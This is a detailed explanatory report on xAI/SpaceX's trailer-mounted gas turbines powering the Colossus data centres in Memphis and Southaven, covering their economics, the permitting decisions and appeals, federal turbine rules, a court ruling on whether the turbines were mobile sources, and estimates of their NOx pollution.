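The premium of $50 per megawatt-hour is also an assumption, and probably not a low one. With gas at $4 per million Btu, fuel for an SMT-130 costs about $39 per megawatt-hour, so paying $50 more than the utility's price leaves a good deal of money for renting and running the machines. The premium would have to exceed $1,300 per megawatt-hour to cancel out everything the cluster earned.

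Under the same assumptions, Colossus 1 would have earned about $1.15 billion and incurred about $43 million in extra power costs over the roughly eight months between its launch and the connection of its substation.

The actual contracts for xAI's newer chips strengthen the case for speed. Google's price of $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs works out to more than $11 per GPU-hour, or about $30 million a day for all of them. Epoch estimates that a cluster of about that many GB200 chips at Colossus 2 draws 239 megawatts. At that load, a premium of $50 per megawatt-hour would cost $287,000 a day, about 1 percent of the rent.

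These earnings are revenue, from which the owner still has to pay for chips, buildings and staff. Most of those expenses are due even if the computers stand idle, so waiting saves little. In 2024 xAI had no tenant at Colossus 1 and was training its own model. Starting early gained it time against competitors, which is harder to value in dollars. The calculation leaves out any harm to people who live near the exhaust.

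According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, an earlier draft of the prospectus put the cost of building the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt. That figure can hardly include the processors, because for a cluster of 110,000 GPUs drawing 239 megawatts it comes to less than $6,000 per GPU, a fraction of what such a chip costs. The article concludes from this figure and Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month that SpaceX recovers its investment in under a month, but the payback would then apply only to the buildings, power and cooling.

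### Buying turbines in a shortage

Turbines have become scarce as more data centres make their own power. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) cites a report from Oak Ridge, home of a federal energy laboratory, that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years. Companies can avoid that wait by using smaller turbines on trailers, especially used ones. The Southaven fleet appears to have been assembled from whatever was available. Its TM2500s come from four generations of the design, and the oldest arrived in the spring and summer of 2026, after many of the newer ones.

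SpaceX also agreed on 30 April 2026 to buy more mobile turbines and related equipment, worth about $2 billion, from an unnamed supplier, according to Gizmodo's report on the company's share-sale filing. WIRED described that deal as still pending in May. Gizmodo reports $925 million for a second purchase, which runs through 2029, while WIRED reports $805 million. The Decoder reports a total of $2.8 billion for both purchases, which supports WIRED's figure.

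In the same filing, SpaceX told investors, "We currently rely significantly on natural gas and gas turbine technology." It said its growth depends partly on affordable gas, the supply of turbines and rules that allow gas to power sites of this size. It also acknowledged that an injunction or the loss of a permit could hurt the AI business, The Decoder reported.

### Replacing the temporary turbines

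Under the July 2026 order, MZX Tech agreed to bring no more trailer-mounted turbines to the Southaven plant after 15 July and to retire all 69 on fixed dates. A permanent plant of 41 turbines, with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, is to replace them, according to a company statement in the Memphis Flyer (2026). Mississippi permitted the 41 turbines in March.

The removals take almost a year. The schedule in the order requires the following:

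| Last day of operation | Turbines | Nameplate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 28 August 2026 | 11 | 290 MW |
| 17 December 2026 | 2 | 55 MW |
| 31 December 2026 | 14 | 231 MW |
| 23 March to 14 July 2027 | 42 | 1,200 MW |

Most of the fleet therefore stays into 2027, and the last 42 turbines alone have as much capacity as the permanent plant. All but 13 have to stop within a year of arriving. The exceptions are SMT-130s with SCR, equipment that removes most of the NOx, and the earliest may run five months past the original limit. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality attributes the extension to supply-chain problems, which have delayed some of the permanent turbines and also make trailer units attractive.

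According to court documents in June, the permanent plant was due to be completed in early 2027. Some of its equipment seems to have arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* describes eight permitted units at the Mississippi site, each able to produce up to 50 megawatts. ProEnergy, a Missouri company, converts them from a type of General Electric engine usually used on Boeing aircraft.

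Even the finished plant may not be enough for Colossus 2. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) quotes SpaceX's plan to add 220,000 processors and more than 400 megawatts of computing there. Epoch projects that the site's computers will need 1,531 megawatts by late February 2027, well above the plant's 1.2 gigawatts even before cooling. The rest would have to come from TVA, from the temporary turbines while they remain, or from generators at other sites. The order bars new trailer units from the Southaven plant, so any that SpaceX receives under its $2 billion agreement would have to go elsewhere.

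## What did the regulators in Tennessee and Mississippi do?

Both regulators gave xAI permits for permanent turbines after roughly six months of review. Neither required a permit for the trailer-mounted turbines that powered the computers in the meantime. The Shelby County Health Department (SCHD) took until July 2025 to explain in writing its position that they needed no permit, while Mississippi's regulator, MDEQ, did so within four days of hearing from xAI. Opponents appealed both permits and lost.

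| Step | Memphis (Colossus 1) | Southaven plant |
|---|---|---|
| First turbines arrive | May or June 2024 | By 1 August 2025 |
| Regulator writes that temporary turbines need no permit | 2 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 |
| xAI applies for permanent turbines | January 2025 | 22 August 2025 |
| Public hearing | April 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| Permit | 2 July 2025, for 15 turbines | 11 March 2026, for 41 turbines |
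| Opponents appeal | 16 July 2025 | 9 April 2026 |
| Result | Dismissed, 15 December 2025 | Permit upheld, 10 November 2026 |

### Who knew about the Memphis site?

The public learned of the project on 5 June 2024, when the Greater Memphis Chamber announced it. Work at the factory was already under way. Justin J. Pearson, a state legislator from Memphis, said that elected officials and economic development leaders had signed nondisclosure agreements and were making decisions without residents, according to Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits*. Bobby White, the chamber's chief government affairs officer, told the outlet that "confidentiality is a hallmark of economic development" and that companies don't have to let residents sign off on every step of a project built without public funds.

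City council members also learned of the project from the press, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned digest of documents in the case.

In July 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) asked SCHD for its records on the factory's address. A county attorney replied on 1 August that the department had no permit applications for the site and no notes of any meeting about xAI, according to an August letter from Memphis Community Against Pollution and its allies. When the attorney replied, the turbines had been at the site for about two months.

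Many residents first heard of the turbines from an SELC press release. Because xAI had not applied for a permit, neighbours had received no public notice and had no chance to comment.

### The 364 days in Memphis

In August 2024 the Shelby County Health Department (SCHD) confirmed that the turbines had no air permit, according to *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (Hardiman, 2024). Someone close to xAI told Hardiman that the company could run them "by right for 364 days" but did not say who had authorised this.

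On 26 August the SELC wrote to SCHD on behalf of Memphis Community Against Pollution and three other groups. They argued that federal emission standards for stationary turbines cover turbines of this size, which rules out any exemption for temporary engines. They were certain that the standards covered the four SMT-130s but less certain about the 14 smaller turbines.

The groups also argued that the county code required SCHD to act. It says that a health officer who has evidence of a violation "shall issue a notice to correct the violation", and can then order the operator to stop if the violation isn't corrected. SCHD had closed another business, the Planter's Gin Company, in December 2021 for operating without a permit. The groups also sent copies of the letter to Tennessee's air regulators and the EPA's regional office.

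SCHD did not order xAI to stop, and by the following April the site had 35 turbines. Permitting the turbines early would have been simpler, because the groups' August 2024 estimate of their potential emissions was about 130 tons of NOx a year, well below the 250-ton threshold for a major source. By the summer of 2025, the SELC estimated that the larger fleet could emit over 2,000 tons a year.

CTC Property applied for a permit in January 2025, about six months after the turbines began running, and its application covered only the 15 turbines that were to be permanent.

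Mayor Paul Young and White both said at different times that only 15 turbines were in use. That can't have been true in April 2025, when the SELC's thermal images showed more than 30 running, but it may have been true by July. SCHD held its public hearing in April. Inside Climate News reported that residents sent the department more than 2,000 comments, most opposed to the turbines.

On 29 May the NAACP demanded an emergency shutdown and accused SCHD and MLGW of failing the public. MLGW replied that it had no authority over turbine permits and that federal law required it to serve any customer in its territory, according to the Tri-State Defender.

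### The permit of 2 July 2025

SCHD's permit for the 15 turbines expires on 2 January 2027. It requires SCR, which the earlier turbines lacked, and limits NOx to 2 parts per million of the exhaust, compared with a federal limit of 25. *xAI Colossus Memphis* gives the turbines' potential to emit as 87 tons of NOx a year, about a third of the threshold for a major source. SCHD said xAI had met all federal, state and local requirements and that it had "carefully reviewed all public comments".

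xAI said the equipment would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", WREG reported. The Greater Memphis Chamber called the turbines a secondary emergency backup, to be used after the batteries. But the permit lets them run around the clock, as the NAACP (2025) pointed out when it appealed. Using them only as backup was a plan, and SCHD could not enforce it.

On the same day, SCHD answered the question the groups had asked ten months earlier. It wrote to the SELC that "no exemption is needed because stationary permitting requirements do not apply to nonroad engines", according to the digest. Nonroad engines are a legal class of movable engines, such as those in construction equipment, and SCHD put temporary turbines of any size in that class. On this view, a turbine removed within 364 days would never need a permit.

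Enforcing that rule required someone to keep track of the dates. The digest reproduces turbine counts that the opponents made from satellite images. They show 14 small turbines of one model on 12 June 2024 and four of that model 384 days later, on 1 July 2025. Unless xAI had swapped machines in the meantime, those four had exceeded the limit before the permit for the others was issued. The opponents said SCHD had done nothing to make xAI remove the turbines that remained without permits.

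### The appeal in Memphis

On 16 July 2025, the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, a Memphis environmental group, appealed to the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board. They asked it to cancel the permit and to declare that large gas turbines can't be nonroad engines.

They also argued that SCHD had issued the wrong kind of permit by treating the 15 turbines as a new minor source. According to the digest, the appeal counted at least 11 other turbines running at the site on the day of the permit, with the potential to emit 560 tons of NOx a year. This argument depended largely on whether those other turbines were nonroad engines. If they were, their emissions dropped out of the site's total and the 15 could qualify as minor. Otherwise, the site was already a major source, and adding 15 turbines was a major modification that required a stricter review.

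The board heard the case on 15 December at the University of Memphis. The mayors of Memphis and Shelby County appoint its members. Six people from each side could speak, but nobody in the audience had signed up to speak in favour of xAI, so the chairman called on people the company had named, the Memphis Flyer reported. One was an xAI manager and another ran the local workforce board.

xAI and SCHD had jointly asked the board to dismiss the appeal. xAI's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud", according to the Tri-State Defender. SCHD's lawyer agreed that it was ambiguous but said the department had applied it correctly, because the EPA had told SCHD in several discussions that temporary turbines needed no permit. After seven hours, the board voted 6–1 to dismiss.

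Accounts of the board's reasoning differ. The Memphis Flyer wrote that the EPA's advice persuaded the board that the permit was lawful. Amanda Garcia, a lawyer with the SELC, said the board had dismissed the case "without consideration of the law and merits". The digest calls it a dismissal for mootness, meaning that xAI had left nothing to decide by removing the temporary turbines. Their removal did count in xAI's favour at the hearing. But mootness explains only part of the dismissal, because the appeal also challenged the permit for the 15 permanent turbines, which were still there.

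SCHD's reliance on the EPA is also hard to assess, because the account of their discussions comes from SCHD's own lawyers. In July 2025, an EPA spokeswoman told Inside Climate News that the agency was working with SCHD to review public concerns. The EPA may have given informal advice by then, but her statement suggests that the question wasn't settled. *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that xAI executives met the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, just over a month before SCHD issued the permit. The timing alone doesn't show that the meeting affected the decision.

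After the vote, *xAI air emissions permit valid* (Hardiman, 2025) reported that the ruling might still come with a policy change. After the EPA stated in January 2026 that large gas turbines need permits, the SELC asked the board to make sure that SCHD changed its approach to turbines without permits, according to the NAACP.

### A reply in four days

Nine days after the Memphis appeal, xAI approached MDEQ, the regulator in Mississippi. Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, wrote on Friday, 25 July 2025, about "plans to build energy resources at our property in DeSoto County", starting with temporary turbines. MDEQ sent a two-paragraph reply the following Tuesday. It exempted the turbines as mobile and temporary because they were on trailers and each was to leave within twelve months.

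In its statement on the appeal, the NAACP (2025) had warned that SCHD's reasoning would let companies run large turbines without permits elsewhere. It also cited press reports that an xAI representative had described the second data centre as "copying and pasting" the first.

MDEQ's two reasons applied to each turbine separately, so they did not limit the number of turbines, which eventually reached 69. xAI's consultants sent MDEQ updates as the fleet grew, but according to Mississippi Today's *State board approves xAI permit, Southaven community left with ‘dread’* (2026), the exemption meant nobody was officially tracking the emissions.

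The twelve-month limit also proved flexible, since the state extended it for some of the turbines in the July 2026 settlement.

Mayo told Mississippi's Permit Board that xAI had worked "closely and transparently" with MDEQ and the EPA. xAI's claim to have followed official advice is stronger in Southaven, where it asked first and had a written answer before installing anything, than in Memphis, where turbines ran for about a year before SCHD put its position in writing. In 2026, however, a federal judge rejected MDEQ's reading of the law.

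### The permit for 41 turbines

MDEQ sent the EPA a draft permit for the permanent plant on 22 December 2025, four months after MZX Tech applied. The official who sent it said his "upper management" wanted the permit out for public comment by 15 January. He asked for the EPA's comments by 6 January, which left the agency about two weeks over the holidays. On 14 January, the day MZX Tech revised its application, EPA staff wrote of a "rush to get this permit finalized". The SELC obtained the emails through records requests, and Mississippi Today published them.

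MDEQ denied that it had rushed or bypassed the process. It said managers had asked whether the draft could be ready in January, if the technical review was complete, because xAI's construction schedule depended partly on the one-year limit for the temporary turbines. That may be a fair account of the emails, but it also means that the timing of the permit review depended on the earlier exemption. A data centre was already running on turbines that were supposed to start leaving in August 2026, and it could lose its power if MDEQ took too long to review the permanent ones.

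Before the public hearing on 17 February, MDEQ said xAI would run temporary turbines while the review continued, according to CNA's *Mississippi holds hearing on xAI data center amid environmental lawsuit threat*. Many speakers complained about noise. Southaven's mayor, Darren Musselwhite, who supports xAI's investment, had said in November that the company promised to fix the noise within days. Just before the hearing, reporters could still hear a constant hum less than a mile from the plant, according to Mississippi Today's *Public gives resounding ‘no’ to proposed xAI Southaven permit* (2026).

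The Permit Board voted three weeks later, on 10 March. MDEQ had announced the meeting on 5 March and answered the public's comments that Saturday. The board met in Jackson, a three-hour drive from Southaven, on the morning of a primary election. According to the NAACP (2026), its members had received a 1,600-page document of public objections only days earlier. Chris Wells, MDEQ's director, replied that the board always meets on the second Tuesday of the month and had received all the comments. His reply explains the date but not why the public got only five days' notice.

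All six members present voted for the permit. Jaricus Whitlock, head of MDEQ's air division, told them that modelling showed the area would stay within national air standards, and that state and EPA staff had thoroughly checked it. Mayo said the permit "goes above and beyond what is required by law", according to the Mississippi Free Press's *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*.

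Residents doubted that xAI would keep to its conditions, given its record in Memphis. They also said they had no way to reach the company. Jason Haley, whose neighbourhood borders the plant, said his only contact was through the mayor. Mississippi Today wrote to xAI's press office and received the reply "Legacy Media Lies", which appeared to be automatic.

### The appeal in Mississippi

On 9 April 2026 the NAACP, the Safe and Sound Coalition (a group of Southaven residents) and Young, Gifted & Green challenged the permit, raising two technical objections that the NAACP summarised that day.

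One objection was that MDEQ had relied largely on xAI's own modelling, which critics said left out or understated pollution from the plant and other nearby sources. If a model leaves out a neighbouring factory, the plant may appear to meet a limit that the combined emissions would exceed.

The other concerned offsets, which are pollution cuts that a new plant must secure from nearby sources to make up for its own emissions. The opponents argued that MDEQ's rules required offsets because the Memphis area, including Southaven, was failing the federal ozone standard. DeSoto County officially meets the standard, and offsets normally apply in areas that officially fail it. The dispute was partly about whether MDEQ should go by the county's official status or by recent ozone readings.

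The Permit Board heard the challenge itself on 9 and 10 November and upheld the permit (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). The summary of the Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* says the agency "ruled in favor of itself". In Memphis, a separate board had at least reviewed the health department's decision, but in Mississippi the board that granted the permit also ruled on the challenge to it.

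Neither outcome would have stopped the temporary turbines in Southaven, which had no permit to cancel. Opponents had to challenge them in federal court.

### Why did officials want the project?

The Greater Memphis Chamber credited the July 2025 permit to the city's "business-friendly regulatory environment". It cited the turbines' low emission limits and xAI's planned $80 million water recycling plant, which would reduce the demand on the city's aquifer by about 4.7 billion gallons a year. The chamber also expected about 500 well-paid jobs. That month, Inside Climate News found 139 openings at xAI, 21 of them in Memphis. Musk later put the water plant on hold until Colossus 2 was complete, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*. The mayor and the head of MLGW publicly urged xAI to finish the plant.

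White said that opponents were obstructing "business continuity", since hospitals and factories use similar equipment. Inside Climate News noted that those operators have permits.

The investment in Mississippi was larger. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, put it at more than $20 billion and wrote that the Southaven data centre had the "full backing" of Governor Tate Reeves. Mayo told the Permit Board that approval would bring jobs and lasting growth to the state and help xAI "lead the global AI race".

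These benefits are reasons to want a data centre, but they don't explain why its turbines should run without permits. Neither regulator cited them as a legal ground for the exemption. SCHD based the exemption on how long the turbines would stay, and MDEQ based it on that and on the turbines being on trailers. Permitted turbines would have brought the same benefits, but later.

### Was the problem slowness?

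A slow permit review normally delays a project, because the company can't lawfully build until the review ends. In Memphis and Southaven, xAI could run its computers while it waited for its permits. More staff at SCHD or MDEQ might have shortened the reviews, but the temporary turbines would still have started when they did.

MDEQ quickly settled the question that mattered most to xAI, deciding in two working days that the turbines needed no permit. It is harder to say whether SCHD was slow, because for ten months people outside the department could not tell whether it was still considering the August 2024 letter or had already made up its mind. Turbines kept arriving throughout that time, and when SCHD did reply, it defended what had happened.

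A later dispute over water permits shows how MDEQ acts when it thinks a company needs a permit. Its staff realised at a meeting on 15 July 2026 that MZX Tech had begun earthworks in Southaven without the permits that protect streams from construction runoff. They inspected the sites the next day and issued two notices of violation on 10 August, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. MDEQ said it would seek the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. SpaceX told investors that the penalties could reach $6.1 million, which at that rate would be 244 days of violations.

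MDEQ had been slow to notice the earthworks. Work at one site seemed to have begun around the start of 2026, and the site's last stormwater permit had expired in 2023. Staff acted within a day of finding out. But MDEQ knew about the turbines before the first one arrived and decided that no permit was necessary.

MDEQ has not withdrawn that decision. After the federal judge found that the agency had misread the law, a spokeswoman said in November 2026 that MDEQ took the opinion seriously but was not a party to the case, and that the order did not bind it. She said MDEQ would make sure its policies complied with the law after the litigation ended.

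## Did turbines on trailers need air permits?

They very probably did. Mississippi exempts "mobile sources" from air permits, and xAI and MDEQ considered a gas turbine on a trailer to be one. But federal rules classify a gas turbine as large as those in Southaven as stationary, even if it sits on wheels and stays only briefly. Judge Debra Brown, who is hearing the NAACP's lawsuit, concluded on 30 October 2026 that the turbines are not mobile sources. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

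### The case for an exemption

Mississippi's plan doesn't define "mobile sources", and MDEQ had agreed in writing that turbines kept on trailers for less than twelve months qualified. xAI based its defence partly on the agency's authority. In its motion to dismiss, the company argued that the Clean Air Act gives states "primary responsibility" for meeting federal air standards, Mississippi Today reported. MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) summarises a later brief, in which xAI accused the NAACP of interfering with the permitting decisions of the bodies Congress had put in charge. A company whose regulator clearly tells it that it doesn't need a permit has a reasonable case for relying on that answer.

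The EPA has also given xAI's side grounds to argue that the law penalises companies for choosing cleaner machines. Portable piston engines, such as diesel generators, can run at one site for up to twelve months without becoming stationary sources. In its *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a rule published on 15 January, the EPA observed that turbines tend to pollute less than piston engines of equal power, and called the absence of similar treatment for temporary turbines "anomalous". It also accepted that getting a permit could take longer than the temporary power is needed.

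That is a good argument for changing the rules, but whether xAI's turbines were exempt in 2025 depends on the definitions in force then.

### What is a mobile source?

Federal regulations define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine (40 CFR 51.50). The NAACP argues that a turbine on a trailer is neither kind of vehicle, because it can't drive itself and doesn't carry anything. To be a mobile source, it would have to be a nonroad engine.

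Under 40 CFR 1068.30, which defines that class, an internal combustion engine can qualify if it is portable or transportable, and being on a trailer is one listed sign that it is. Gas turbines are internal combustion engines, as the EPA accepts. The weight of xAI's turbines, which the NAACP stresses, does not alone rule them out, because their makers sell them as machines that can be moved from site to site.

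The definition also has exclusions, and two of them matter here:

- A portable engine is not a nonroad engine if it stays at one location for more than twelve months.
- No engine is a nonroad engine if it is subject to a federal performance standard for new stationary sources.

Performance standards are national emission limits that the EPA sets for categories of new equipment. The standards for gas turbines apply to any turbine that can burn at least 10 million Btu of fuel an hour. The smallest turbines in Southaven, the SMT-130s, burn about 159 million Btu an hour at full power, nearly 16 times the threshold. At the same efficiency, a turbine producing about 1 megawatt would meet the threshold.

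By the same calculation, the smaller turbines in Memphis were probably also large enough for the federal standards to apply, though local groups were less sure about these in 2024. If each unit produced 2.5 megawatts, as reported, it would have had to turn about 85 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity to stay below the threshold, far more than any gas turbine can.

The standards apply only to stationary turbines, but the EPA wrote in the January rule that a turbine can sit on a vehicle or trailer for portability and still count as stationary. It counts a turbine as stationary unless the turbine propels itself or is meant to move while it works, as a lawnmower engine does. The turbines in Southaven stand still, connected to a gas line, for as long as they run, so their wheels don't make them nonroad engines. The EPA added that vehicle-mounted turbines had already been subject to the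 two earlier sets of standards, from 1979 and 2006, so the standards covered them well before MDEQ wrote to xAI in July 2025.

### Where does the twelve-month rule come from?

The twelve-month rule is part of the definition of a nonroad engine and in practice applies to piston engines. The EPA exempts temporary piston engines from the performance standards for stationary equipment and regulates them under Title II of the Clean Air Act, which covers vehicles and other mobile engines. The site doesn't need an air permit for such an engine. Title II puts the main duty on the manufacturer, which needs a certificate that the engine meets emission limits.

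Suppose a diesel generator and an SMT-130 each arrive on a trailer and leave after nine months. The federal tests would classify them as follows.

| Test | Diesel generator | SMT-130 turbine |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an internal combustion engine? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it portable or transportable? | Yes | Yes, if the trailer is enough |
| Does it stay for twelve months or less? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it free of the performance standards for stationary equipment? | Yes, while it is temporary | No |
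| Result | Nonroad engine | Stationary source |

The turbine doesn't qualify as a nonroad engine even on its first day, so the length of its stay makes no difference. A short stay can keep an engine in the nonroad class only if nothing else excludes it. SCHD, with its 364-day limit, and MDEQ, with its twelve-month limit, both treated a short stay as sufficient by itself.

The piston-engine exemption relies on Title II standards, which don't exist for turbines like these. The EPA gave this as its reason for refusing to fully exempt temporary turbines in January 2026, warning that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". Southaven was in roughly that position, because MDEQ's letter removed the permit and the site's emission limits with it, and no engine certificate took the permit's place.

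MDEQ's other reason was that the turbines were temporary. According to the NAACP, neither xAI's request nor MDEQ's reply cited a legal basis for exempting temporary turbines. Mississippi's plan lets the Permit Board issue permits that cover the whole state or several areas to facilities "located only temporarily at a site". That provision would make little sense if temporary facilities needed no permit.

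The exemption also relied on xAI's intention to remove each turbine within a year, which nobody could enforce. The NAACP compared it to "a pinky swear". Under the July 2026 settlement, 13 of the turbines don't even have to meet MDEQ's time limit.

### Is parking a trailer construction?

xAI could also argue that it never built anything. The PSD permit is due before "actual construction" begins, and parking a trailer does not obviously count as permanent physical work.

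However, foundations and underground pipes do count. Besides the concrete pads, transformers, and gas, water and power lines in Southaven, the NAACP's engineer found exhaust stacks added to some turbines and three buildings that were probably switch houses, which route electric current. The engineer judged that removing it all would take significant time.

xAI might answer that some of this work was for the permanent plant. That would not help with anything built before 11 March 2026, because the permanent plant had no permit until then either. At least the gas and power connections must have existed by November 2025, when 18 turbines were already supplying Colossus 2. But the engineer was working for the plaintiffs, and whether particular pipes and slabs count as permanent is a question of fact that a court would have to settle.

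Whether the plant needs a PSD permit also depends on how much it could emit. The NAACP's engineer estimated that the 33 turbines photographed in April 2026 could emit about 2,508 tons of NOx a year, an average of 76 tons each. At that average, four turbines would exceed the 250-ton threshold for a major source. The NAACP also claims that xAI lacked Mississippi's own construction permit, which has no such threshold.

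### What did the EPA change in January 2026?

The EPA wrote the January rule because it was long overdue to review its turbine standards. The law requires a review at least every eight years, and the EPA had last revised the standards in 2006. A 2022 lawsuit led to a court-approved timetable, and the EPA published its proposal in December 2024, after Colossus 1 had opened but before xAI bought the Southaven site. In the proposal, the agency asked the public whether temporary turbines should have lighter standards or a full exemption.

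The EPA chose lighter standards. An operator can use them on the following terms:

- The turbine can burn up to 850 million Btu an hour. That is about 88 megawatts of output at the SMT-130's efficiency, so every model in Southaven is small enough.
- It can stay at one location for up to 24 months.
- When it burns natural gas, its NOx must not exceed 25 parts per million of the exhaust. Most trailer-mounted turbines can meet that limit without SCR.
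- The operator must keep the manufacturer's certification on site and, for a turbine more than five years old, proof of a test within the past five years. There is no annual test.
- Replacing the turbine with another temporary one, or moving it elsewhere on the same site, does not restart the 24 months. If a turbine stays too long, the EPA treats it as never having been temporary, and the operator may be liable for the whole period.

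A turbine doesn't have to be portable to qualify, because the EPA dropped that condition to spare operators and regulators complicated decisions about what counts as portable. MDEQ's approach is almost the opposite.

A major source still needs a permit, but temporary status can also make one easier to obtain. When a company applies for a PSD permit, the regulator can leave out temporary emissions in forecasting whether the plant will breach air quality standards. The EPA has used a 24-month limit for this purpose since 1978, and the new category gives operators a simple way to show that they meet it. Because the 25-parts limit is enforceable, regulators can also take it into account when they calculate a plant's potential to emit. For smaller sites, the EPA suggested that states issue general permits, which set the same conditions for many similar plants.

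The EPA also provided for a real exemption in the future. If it adopts Title II standards for portable turbines, units certified under them will no longer count as stationary, and sites will not need air permits for them. Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's advice to the industry, points out that adopting these standards requires a separate rulemaking. The provision is evidence against xAI's reading of the law, because the EPA would not have needed it if turbines on trailers were already mobile sources.

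### Did the rule close a loophole?

In the January rule, the EPA restated that turbines on trailers are stationary. It considered a new exemption and decided against it for the time being. Some news reports described the rule as closing a loophole, but Floodlight was closer to the text when it wrote that the EPA had "reiterated its decades-old policy".

The changes mostly made things easier for operators. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* compares the final rule with the 2024 proposal, which would have based the standards on SCR for a much wider range of turbines. The final standards are based on SCR only for new large turbines that run at more than 45 percent of their capacity over a year.

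MDEQ told Floodlight that the turbines were "portable/mobile units under state law" and that the January rule hadn't changed this. MDEQ was right that the rule made no difference on this point, but this doesn't help its case, because the earlier federal standards already covered turbines on trailers. For the same reason, the new rule's effective date hardly matters. The rule itself gives 15 January 2026, while a correction the EPA issued later that year gives 16 March.

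A more technical objection is that the January rule deals with performance standards and may not affect PSD permits. In *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, expected the parties to argue about this. The definition of a nonroad engine connects the two, because it excludes any engine subject to a performance standard. A turbine covered by the standards therefore loses its only way to count as a mobile source and avoid a permit.

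The EPA's actions were less consistent than its written position. SCHD's lawyers said the agency had told them that temporary turbines needed no permit. After the January rule, the EPA declined to answer Floodlight's questions about xAI's turbines and referred permit questions to local authorities. In July, Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, supported the Justice Department's request to dismiss the NAACP's case. But that request, *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (Department of Justice, 2026), relies on the government's discretion over when to enforce the law. It mentions Mississippi's decision that no permits were necessary but doesn't defend the reading of "mobile" behind that decision.

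### What did Judge Brown decide?

xAI asked the court to dismiss the case for three reasons, one of which was that the turbines were mobile and so exempt. Brown rejected all three in a 28-page opinion. In a passage quoted by The Vanguard USA, she wrote that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's State Implementation Plan. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported that she reached this conclusion through the federal rules that the plan adopts. That removes the advantage xAI had drawn from Mississippi's failure to define the term.

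Brown also considered xAI's reliance on MDEQ's letter. She found that the agency had "fairly notified" the company of its position, but that this position did not bind the court. The NAACP argues that liability under the Clean Air Act is strict, meaning that an operator can break the law without intending to. If so, the letter would not excuse xAI, but it could reduce a penalty, because the Act requires courts to consider an operator's good-faith efforts to comply.

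The ruling does not find xAI liable. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The NAACP still has to prove those facts, including its emission figures. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the NAACP's legal teams, calls the plant illegal, but the court has yet to decide that. xAI could also challenge Brown's reading of "mobile source" on appeal.

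Her decision concerns Mississippi's plan and does not bind courts in Tennessee. Its reasoning is still awkward for SCHD, which had defended the Memphis turbines by calling them nonroad engines. In both states, that federal category excludes turbines subject to the performance standards.

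## How much pollution did the turbines cause, and what harm has been shown?

The Southaven turbines were probably the largest industrial source of NOx in the Memphis area by 2026. Two satellites recorded a sharp rise in nitrogen dioxide (NO2), the part of NOx that irritates the lungs, over the surrounding neighbourhoods. One research team estimates that the exhaust causes about four premature deaths a year, most of them outside Mississippi. The evidence for Colossus 1 is more limited and suggests a smaller effect on air quality.

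A plant's actual emissions can be well below its potential to emit, and the harm depends on where the wind carries the exhaust and who breathes it.

### What could the turbines emit?

An engineer working for the NAACP estimated that the Southaven plant, when it had 27 turbines, could emit 1,733 US tons (2,000 pounds each) of NOx, 588 tons of carbon monoxide and 182 tons of PM2.5 a year. With 33 turbines, the estimates rose to 2,508 tons of NOx, 837 of carbon monoxide and 236 of PM2.5. The fleet then more than doubled. The SELC later estimated emissions of over 5,000 tons of NOx, 400 tons of PM2.5 and 47 tons of formaldehyde (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, 2026).

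Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* got a similar result for NOx from manufacturers' data that xAI's consultants had sent to MDEQ. It calculated that 30 of the turbines could emit nearly 2,500 tons a year if they ran constantly at 80 percent of capacity. But its figure for carbon monoxide, 4,000 tons, is almost five times the NAACP's figure for 33 turbines, so potential carbon monoxide emissions are much less certain. Reuters compared the NOx total with a 100-ton threshold for federal operating permits, not PSD permits.

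The next largest industrial source of NOx in the 11 counties around Memphis emitted 743 tons in the most recent year on record, according to the NAACP. This ranking compares that source's actual emissions with the maximum xAI's plant could emit, but the 27 turbines would have exceeded 743 tons at an average of 43 percent of their maximum.

In August 2024, Memphis Community Against Pollution estimated the first 18 turbines' emissions at 130 tons of pollution, which would have ranked them ninth among polluters in Shelby County. After the fleet grew to 35 turbines, the SELC estimated that it could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons.

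| Turbines | Capacity | Potential NOx, tons a year | Tons per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, first 18 | 99 MW | 130 | 1.3 |
| Memphis, 35 in April 2025 | 421 MW | 1,200 to 2,000 | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| Memphis, 15 with a permit | 247 MW | 87 | 0.35 |
| Southaven, first 27 | 495 MW | 1,733 | 3.5 |
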